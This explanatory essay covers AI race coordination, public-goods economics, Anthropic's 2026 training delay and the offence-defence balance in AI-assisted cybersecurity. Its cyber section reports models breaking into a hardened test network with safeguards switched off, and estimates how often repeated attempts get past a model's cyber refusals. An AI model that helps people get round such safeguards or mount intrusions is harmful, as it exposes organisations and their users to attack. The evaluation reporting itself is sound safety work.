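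*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports a different habit. People who want to improve an object, an idea or a situation tend to look for something to add, and may settle for an adequate addition without considering whether removing something would be better. Fillon, Souchet and Girandola repeated and extended one of the experiments for *People overlook subtractive change* (2022). FORRT's database of replications lists their attempt as successful in its entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*. Their participants suggested 1,155 additions and 297 subtractions, so about a fifth of the ideas involved removing something. The count doesn't show how many of the ideas were good, and some situations may offer more useful things to add.

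This habit could favour mirroring strategies, which add whatever people think is missing. But removal strategies often add something too, such as a security key or a fine on racing. The habit also has exceptions. *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary in *Nature*, points out that people imagining how an event could have gone differently are more likely to undo something they did than to add something they failed to do. A team reviewing an AI accident might therefore think of removing a risky feature more readily than a team planning a new product would.

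These experiments are weak evidence that AI safety researchers propose coordination or oversight out of habit. The participants in the 2013 crime study were online workers who earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work. Someone who has spent years on AI safety has had much more time to consider alternatives, although the research on therapists suggests that experts sometimes still match the treatment to the cause.

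Matching the solution to the problem can also lead to the right answer. The people who wanted to catch the beast were sensible, since hunting is a good response to a dangerous animal. To test whether matching misleads AI researchers, someone could give two groups of them the same facts about a race between developers, but tell one group that the companies had failed to coordinate and the other that the market rewarded haste. Independent experts could then judge the researchers' proposals without knowing which description each researcher had read. If the groups proposed different plans of equal quality, the wording would have influenced them without doing any harm.

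## Can one careful actor protect everyone?

Whether one careful actor is enough depends on how everyone's efforts combine. A hospital that secures its computers protects its own patients whatever other hospitals do, but an AI developer that avoids causing a disaster may protect nobody if a rival causes one. Economists have studied this problem for asteroids, diseases and the climate.

### Best shots, weakest links and sums

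Public goods benefit people whether or not they pay. In the early 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer began to classify these goods by how individual contributions combine, according to the Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015). Suppose three countries contribute 1, 4 and 10 units of effort.

| Type of good | Level of the good | With efforts of 1, 4 and 10 | If the smallest rises by 1 | If the largest rises by 1 |
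|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Weakest-link | min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Summation | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ | 15 | 16 | 16 |

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one successful interception saves everyone. A commentary in Resources, from the think tank Resources for the Future, describes a scenario in which astronomers discover an asteroid that will wipe out humanity in 25 years. A single country would then have enough reason to pay for the whole project. The incentive is weaker for smaller asteroids, such as the one that injured as many as 1,500 people in Russia in 2013, because most countries can expect a small asteroid to land somewhere else.

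Everyone may also wait for somebody else to act. In experiments, Hirshleifer and Glenn Harrison found that free riding could be worse with best-shot goods than with other types, though participants contributed more to every type of good than simple theory predicted.

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a summation good, since a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from.

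The economist Scott Barrett added a type called mutual restraint, which countries supply by not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. One violation can ruin it, as with a weakest-link good such as smallpox eradication. But a promise of restraint is harder to enforce, because a country may want to keep its nuclear weapons even if everyone else gives theirs up, whereas it usually wants to be rid of smallpox if everyone else is getting rid of it. Barrett also included shared standards, such as those for oil tankers, which need little enforcement because a country seldom gains by leaving the common standard.

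### Which type is AI safety?

AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-term effects of AI, applied Barrett's scheme to a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligent AI. It classed the technical problem of making such an AI safe as a best-shot good, because one country's solution could serve everyone. It expected governments to seriously try to solve this problem if they weren't racing. It classed sharing the AI's benefits fairly as a matter of mutual restraint, because whichever government controlled the AI would be tempted to keep them for itself.

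*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that no single label fits AI safety. It separates technical tools, scientific knowledge and the institutions that govern AI. A powerful state might supply some of these alone because its own benefit exceeds the cost. But the paper warns that great powers acting separately may also provoke one another into racing.

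These papers mostly classify kinds of work, but the type of good also depends on the threat. A precaution that is very valuable against one threat can be almost useless against another.

If three developers have independent chances of 1%, 1% and 20% of causing a catastrophe by accident, the chance that all three avoid one is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or 78.4%.

| What changes | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|
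| Nothing | 78.4% |
| One careful developer eliminates its risk | 79.2% |
| Both careful developers eliminate theirs | 80.0% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 88.2% |

This is close to a summation good, because when the risks are small, the total danger is roughly their sum. Making one careful developer perfectly safe improves the world's chances by only 0.8 percentage points, while halving the risk at the careless one improves them by 9.8. A careful company with a spare million dollars might therefore do more good by spending it on a careless rival's safety than on its own.

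Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem. Suppose three chatbots refuse 99%, 99% and 50% of requests for help with a weapon. A criminal who knows this will use the third, so the public's protection is 50%. If one of the stricter companies raised its refusal rate to 99.9%, the public would be no safer from this criminal.

A careful developer matters much more if the first company to build a very powerful AI determines what happens to everyone, which is one argument for a safety-minded company to stay in the race. The reader RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic this way in a LessWrong discussion, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, started by StanislavKrym (2026). He supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds such an AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. On those numbers, Anthropic would be wrong to drop out.

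The argument depends on how the rivals respond. If three developers are equally likely to win, the average chance of a good outcome is 66.7% with the careful one in the race and 60% without it. But if its presence makes the other two hurry, and their chances of a good outcome fall from 60% to 50%, the average is 60% and the careful developer's participation hasn't helped. In most versions of the 2013 race model, an extra team made the race more dangerous.

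In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's "Race to the Top". He writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example, and so encourages other companies both to race and to set an example. He thinks the example isn't worth the racing because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes.

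A published safety method is closer to a best-shot good, since one team can discover it and everyone can use it. If a new method halved the risk at all three developers in the accident example, the chance of avoiding an accident would rise to 89.1%. Amodei's strategy relies partly on this, since he expects other companies to adopt the technical improvements Anthropic publishes.

But publishing a method doesn't make anyone use it. If the careless developer ignored it, the chance of escaping would be only 79.2%, no better than if one careful developer had eliminated its own risk. A low alignment tax makes adoption more likely. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety research also makes models more capable, so a company or government may not want its rivals to have it.

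### How countries supplied goods that needed everyone

Smallpox killed more than a million people a year when the campaign to eradicate it began. Almost all of them lived in poor countries, but rich countries also stood to gain, because eradication would let them stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers hadn't isolated that patient and vaccinated the people around him, the disease might still exist.

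A shared interest in ending smallpox was not enough to get every country to take part. In 1960 a World Health Organization (WHO) conference urged countries with smallpox to run their campaigns at the same time, so that they wouldn't keep reinfecting one another. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a history of the campaign written for people working on malaria, describes how Brazil, which had the most smallpox in the Americas, and many African countries declined to start vaccination programmes. From 1967 the WHO had money set aside for smallpox, and even small amounts helped give countries a reason to do more.

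Protecting the ozone layer is a summation good, so one would expect more free riding. CFCs, chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted CFCs and is one of the most successful environmental treaties.

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* suggests several reasons. The danger was easy to explain, scientists agreed on its cause, and manufacturers had reasonable substitutes for CFCs. Most countries calculated that they would gain more than they paid, and some influential ones would have done so even if they acted alone. The treaty also banned much of the trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, so a factory couldn't escape the rules by moving to one of them and selling back to members.

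A trade ban can make a selfish country want to join a treaty. Suppose there are ten countries, and joining costs each one 4 more than it gains from its own cuts. Without a ban, nobody joins. Now suppose members refuse to trade with non-members, so each country outside the treaty loses 1 for every country inside. If only two countries have joined, the others lose 2 by staying out, which is still better than losing 4 by joining. Once more than four have joined, staying out costs more than joining, so all the remaining countries want to join.

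The members lose trade as well. If every member also loses 1 for each country outside the treaty, a country will join only when at least seven others have. A coalition that is too small may therefore harm its members without attracting any others.

*Earth stewardship*, citing Barrett, describes this kind of change as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Each country then prefers to join if enough others will, so the main task is to get enough of them to act together. The Montreal Protocol thus combined a mirroring strategy with a removal strategy. The treaty coordinated the countries, while the trade ban and the substitutes removed much of the reason to cheat.

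Resources contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which gave countries little reason to join or comply. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but about ten years later its emissions were more than 30% above its limit. Even perfect compliance would not have stopped global emissions from rising.

A treaty on AI could use access to advanced chips or rich customers the way the ozone treaty used trade. That would work only as long as outsiders couldn't make good enough chips themselves. Substitutes may also be harder to find. A refrigerator maker could change the coolant and still sell refrigerators, but a company that hopes to build superintelligence may not accept a safer, narrower product instead.

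### Agreeing on a limit that nobody can see

The threat of some catastrophes makes cooperation easier. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) argues that countries can coordinate easily if they know exactly how much pollution would trigger a disaster and the disaster would be much worse than the cost of avoiding it. Each country then knows that its own cheating could trigger the disaster for everyone.

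Barrett explains this with an experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and they weren't allowed to communicate. If the fund reached €120, they kept their remaining money. If it didn't, each had a 90% chance of losing it. Players would each keep €20 if everyone gave €2 every round, but could expect only €4 if no one gave anything. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target.

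Barrett thinks a treaty would have helped the other five. Suppose all six players agree to give €20, and then one withdraws. The remaining five would do best to reduce their total contribution to €84. The player who left must either pay the missing €36 or risk losing everything, and can expect to end up with €4 either way, compared with €20 for staying in the treaty. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes a more general version of this mechanism, in which members of a coalition do more when somebody joins and less when somebody leaves, so they can reward and punish without a world government.

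This works much less well when nobody knows the threshold. With a known target of €120, a player who gives €1 too little loses about €18 on average. If the target is instead equally likely to be anywhere from €60 to €180, giving €1 less makes disaster only 0.75 percentage points more likely. That costs the player about 15 cents on average, while the euro kept is worth about 54 cents, even allowing for the chance of losing it. Everyone has the same reason to give a little less, so contributions fall.

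AI developers don't know where their threshold is either. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he argues that the driver needs to stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85. The fog is a good reason to stop, but on Barrett's analysis it also makes it harder for several drivers to agree to stop, because none of them can tell whether one more metre matters.

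In Barrett's model, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference. Research that shows at what point AI becomes dangerous could therefore do more for a treaty than research that refines estimates of the damage. Governments could agree on a limit, such as a cap on computing, without knowing that point, but the limit would deter cheating less if they doubted that disaster lay just beyond it.

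### Anthropic's six weeks

The training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 was a small test of what one company can do alone. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

One developer's restraint delays the danger only until a rival builds a dangerous AI. Suppose the leading developer will build one in 100 days, and its rivals in 130 and 190 days. If the leader alone pauses for six weeks, the first dangerous AI arrives on day 130, so the world gains 30 days. Pausing for a year would gain no more time. If all three pause for six weeks, the first dangerous AI arrives on day 142.

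The estimated effect of Anthropic's delay is much smaller than 30 days. Lifland, whose colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast AI development, reports that their model gives a median delay of only two to three days in reaching dangerous capabilities, mainly because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its other research. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the effect, but not by much.

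Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

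| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones, with a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days until superintelligence |

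The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting project, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. Still, both are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit what a single developer can achieve. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares the best of these models with the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. For each open-weight model, he finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177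 days behind. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

If a company withdraws its newest public model as too dangerous, anyone may be able to download a similar one within about three or four months. The gap could be longer for models that companies never release, as Raschka notes. It might also grow if the leaders slowed down, since followers learn from them. But six weeks is nearly half of a 93-day lead, a lot for one company to give up in exchange for two or three days.

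Anthropic also had an aim besides delaying dangerous AI. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to improve its model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model immediately, without spending three months catching up. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If these staff prevent a theft or find a better method that others adopt, the delay will have been far more valuable than the forecast implies.

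The delay may also influence other people. If it raises the chance of a year-long, industry-wide slowdown by one percentage point, that adds 3.65 days of slowdown on average, which is more than the direct effect. Lifland sees some value in practising waiting periods before they become more important, and he favours a much larger pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

A signal is only useful if people believe it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public promise, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Independent evaluators inside the company could tell outsiders more reliably whether the pause was real.

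Some evidence suggests that others follow Anthropic's example. Amodei writes that after Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators, a White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic's decision led to the accord, and admitting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice for a company than falling behind.

### The legal risk of slowing down together

AI companies could achieve more by agreeing to a joint delay than by delaying alone, but competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to give customers less. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent subscribers across the United States.

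The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite the public replies in which leaders of the other three companies supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement from July. These are allegations, and public statements of support may not amount to an agreement. But the lawsuit shows how easily a company could get into legal trouble just by trying to find out whether its rivals would cooperate.

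The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and they accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption from competition law. In effect, they would let companies slow down individually, which does least to slow the race, but require government approval for agreements to slow down together, which do more.

Their suspicion is not unreasonable, because companies can use safety as an excuse to limit competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition lawyers and economists whether AI companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Most said no, and one pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many wanted clearer guidance from the government, such as a letter telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such a letter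 could cover a narrow agreement on testing or security. It would be a weak basis for an agreement to develop AI more slowly, and it would not necessarily stop customers from suing.

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they could begin work without one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In October the Trump administration described their request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

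A law that set the same limits for every company would make a private agreement unnecessary. It would also cover the careless developer, whose risk could be reduced the most. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, and an American law would not bind developers in China.

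## Software security when attackers and defenders both have AI

An organisation can repair its own computers without anyone's consent, so software security is a good test of unilateral defence. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws. But they are just as useful to attackers, and it isn't obvious which side gains more.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. It compares defence to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little, because an invader can go round the end. Doubling the spending completes the wall and makes it far more than twice as valuable. A contest can therefore favour the attacker when both sides spend little and the defender when both spend a lot.

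One measure of the attacker's advantage is the number of software flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*), so the attacker alone knows about *Np*(1 − *p*) flaws on average. With 100 flaws, that is 9 when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and about 1 when it is 0.99. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker until *p* reaches 0.5, and help the defender after that.

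The model also shows which side gains more from its next discovery, a comparison close to the one Nitze wanted for missile shields. When each side has found 10% of the flaws, the attacker's next discovery has a 90% chance of being one the defender has missed, while the defender's has only a 10% chance of taking a flaw away from the attacker. Once each side has found 90%, these chances are reversed. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that, at low levels of effort, their model's results match the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that defenders gain little by searching because attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws.

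Some contests may never come to favour the defender. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, then on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably works like this, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Software is different because a program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, so a defender could eventually find them all.

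Programmers add new flaws as they change real programs, so defenders reach the favourable end of the curve only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them. Even an average of one remaining flaw may be too many. At *p* = 0.99, there is still a 63% chance that the attacker knows at least one flaw the defender has missed, although some break-ins require several.

Assuming that the two sides search independently is probably too pessimistic, since they may use similar AI models and find many of the same flaws. If each side finds each of *N* flaws with probability *p*, and their discoveries have a correlation of *r*, the expected number known only to the attacker is *Np*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With *N* = 100 and *p* = 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the expected number from 25 to 10.

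Nobody knows how many flaws a large program has, so it is hard to say where on the curve it lies. Two teams could estimate the number by searching the program separately. If one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50 and 30 are on both lists, the second team has found half of what the first team found. That suggests it has found about half of all the flaws, so there are roughly 100. If both teams use the same model, though, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

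### Finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it

The model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they patch only a share *q* of those flaws in time, the attacker can use any flaw he finds that they haven't patched, which leaves *Np*(1 − *qp*) usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | If they patch 80% | If they patch 40% |
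|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 99% | 1 | 20.6 | 59.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 60 |

If defenders patch 80% of the flaws they find, 20 remain open even when both sides know about all 100. If they patch half or less, the number of usable flaws keeps rising as the tools improve, so each improvement leaves the defender worse off, even when both sides get it at the same time.

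Many organisations may be in that position. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. These figures describe policies rather than the share of flaws that businesses patch, but they make 80% look optimistic for an ordinary company.

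Murphy and Stone think this neglect has been fairly rational, because there are more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of bringing in $20,000, so it is worth $1,000 on average. If the attack takes $3,000 of a skilled criminal's time, it isn't worth carrying out, and the firm saves money by ignoring security. If AI reduces the cost to $200, the firm becomes a target even though its security hasn't changed. The firm may still spend too little on protection, because it seldom has to pay for the harm to customers whose data it loses. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to invest only after an attack has hurt them.

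Events in 2026 have mostly fitted this account. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. By early November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was saying that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin, 2026).

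Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. We would expect this if slow patching were the main problem, because attackers don't need a secret flaw when so many organisations have left known ones open.

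An organisation can also use a removal strategy, reducing the number of flaws an attacker can reach by disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet or deleting software it no longer uses. Cutting the reachable flaws from 100 to 40 reduces the number the attacker can use by 60%, however good the search tools are and however slowly anyone patches. Programming languages and mathematical proofs that prevent whole classes of flaw have a similar effect.

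### What happened when AI attacked and defended

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between AI attackers and AI defenders, each lasting 15 minutes, on a commercial training site. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to protect its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

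| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and its services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| It did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders appear to be well ahead if patching a single flaw counts as success. The lead disappears if they must also keep their services running, as any real company must. Only 11 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw did both. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and defence under the stricter definitions of success, but with 46 teams they could easily have missed a moderate one.

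The defending agents also started with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only an address. This is realistic, since a company controls its own computers, but it means the contest compared two different jobs. Some of the researchers work for the company whose software ran the agents, and they conclude that defenders urgently need to adopt such software. The models have also improved greatly since then. The finding that will last is probably that a hasty repair can accomplish part of what the attacker wanted.

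A much harder test took place in November 2026. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many of the best practices for defence. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate route for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the protected research systems in every completed run, without human help.

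*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

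The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches issued since the start of September. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services. However, AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better tools or a skilled human partner could have improved the models' results.

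The lack of active defenders matters most for the offence–defence balance. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed, whereas Cloudflare's staff spotted their phishing attack almost at once. Zero Energy shows that a well-built network is not enough by itself against the best models. It doesn't show how a defender with an equally good model would do, because nobody responded to the attack. AISI also didn't repair the weaknesses and rerun the test, so nobody knows how much it would cost the attacker to succeed again.

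AISI said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The security company Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The term "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences.

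The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Most British businesses had no policy of patching within two weeks.

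### The cost of patching in a hurry

PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found both in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Defenders found the flaws before attackers did, as supporters of defensive AI would hope.

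However, news of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. They needed nobody's permission to do this, but it denied readers some of the access that an attack might have disrupted. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. The emergency response may have worked, or attackers may have been slower than people feared.

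Patching quickly has its own risks. Suppose a company has a patch that, if installed untested, has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, for an average loss of $10,000. A week of testing reduces that loss to $1,000, but each day the flaw stays open carries a 0.05% chance of a $2 million break-in, which adds $7,000 over the week. Testing first is better, with an average loss of $8,000 instead of $10,000. If AI makes a break-in four times as likely, the average loss from break-ins during that week rises to $28,000, and the company should install the patch at once and accept more outages.

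Rushed patching may already be causing outages at some organisations. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages within a week. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage, so the week's outages as a whole are only weak evidence about the effects of rushed patching.

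Better testing would reduce the conflict between speed and reliability. If AI could test a patch in an hour as thoroughly as people do in a week, the company in the example could have both. Balassone and colleagues' contest suggests that AI was not good at such testing in 2025, though the agents had only 15 minutes.

### Giving defenders a head start

Some developers give defenders strong models before anyone else, a policy called differential access. The policy aims to give defenders an advantage by letting them find more flaws than attackers do, and a developer can adopt it without its rivals' consent. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* describes a limited release to vetted experts of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security version of an OpenAI model.

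The advantage lasts until attackers can get an equally good model. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best ones in cybersecurity. That is about twice the gap Raschka later found for general ability. Earlier in the year, AISI had put the lag at about four months, down from the six to ten months it found in 2025, according to The Decoder. But AISI's comparison did not cover the large jump closed models made in April, which may explain why Epoch AI's estimate is longer.

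A lag of six or seven months matters a lot when models improve this fast. AISI measures a model's cyber ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete reliably. In February it estimated that this task length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a defender whose model is six and a half months ahead of the attacker's can use it for tasks about 2.6 times as long. Newer models have improved faster than the trend, so the advantage could be larger.

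The 100-flaw program shows how much such a lead can achieve. If each side finds 30% of the flaws with ordinary models, and defenders patch 80% of those they find, the attacker has about 23 usable flaws.

| Situation | Attacker finds | Defender finds | Defender patches | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have ordinary models | 30% | 30% | 80% | 23 |
| Only the defender has a better model | 30% | 80% | 80% | 11 |
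| The attacker catches up | 80% | 80% | 80% | 29 |
| The attacker catches up, but the defender has improved its patching | 80% | 80% | 95% | 19 |

The head start halves the danger while it lasts. Defenders keep a benefit afterward only if they use the time to fix their systems. If they only search for flaws, they end up with more exploitable flaws than they began with. Six months is enough for 13 fortnightly rounds of updates, but not for a hospital to replace every old machine whose manufacturer no longer issues patches.

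Who gets early access therefore matters. The maker of a widely used program can find a flaw once and fix it for every customer, whereas a small clinic may have nobody who could use the model safely. The clinic still has to install the fix, so early access for software makers helps most when customers' machines update automatically, which is a form of passive protection. Governments can also experiment on their own systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre is testing frontier models for the defence of public services.

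Attackers don't have to wait for open models if they can misuse closed ones. OpenAI says that when it tested attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if someone made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for those it considers risky, so a person who keeps trying may lose access before succeeding. The NCSC has found attackers using cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed ones.

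Stricter limits can also hold back legitimate defenders, whose requests often look like an attacker's. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that automated attacks would probably grow faster than automated defences. A hospital using an AI agent on its own network has to worry about what the agent might break, while a criminal using one on a stranger's network does not.

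### Cryptography and the hard problem beneath it

Cryptography gives the defender an advantage that ordinary software doesn't. Attackers and defenders who search software for flaws are looking for the same things. With encryption, the owner has a secret key that the attacker lacks, and the designers choose a problem that is easy to solve with the key and extremely hard without it.

As long as an attacker can only guess at a key, more computing power for both sides favours the defender. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. If AI helped the attacker build a machine a thousand times faster, the defender could cancel the gain by adding ten bits to the key.

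The defender's advantage lasts only as long as the mathematical problem behind the encryption stays hard, so a better method of attack is far more dangerous than a faster machine. Suppose a mathematician finds a shortcut that reduces the work from 2ⁿ steps to 2ⁿᐟ², where *n* is the length of the key. The same machine could break the 128-bit key in at most 18 seconds, though doubling the key's length would restore the original protection. If the shortcut needed only *n*³ steps, doubling the key would make the attacker's work just eight times harder, and no practical key would be long enough.

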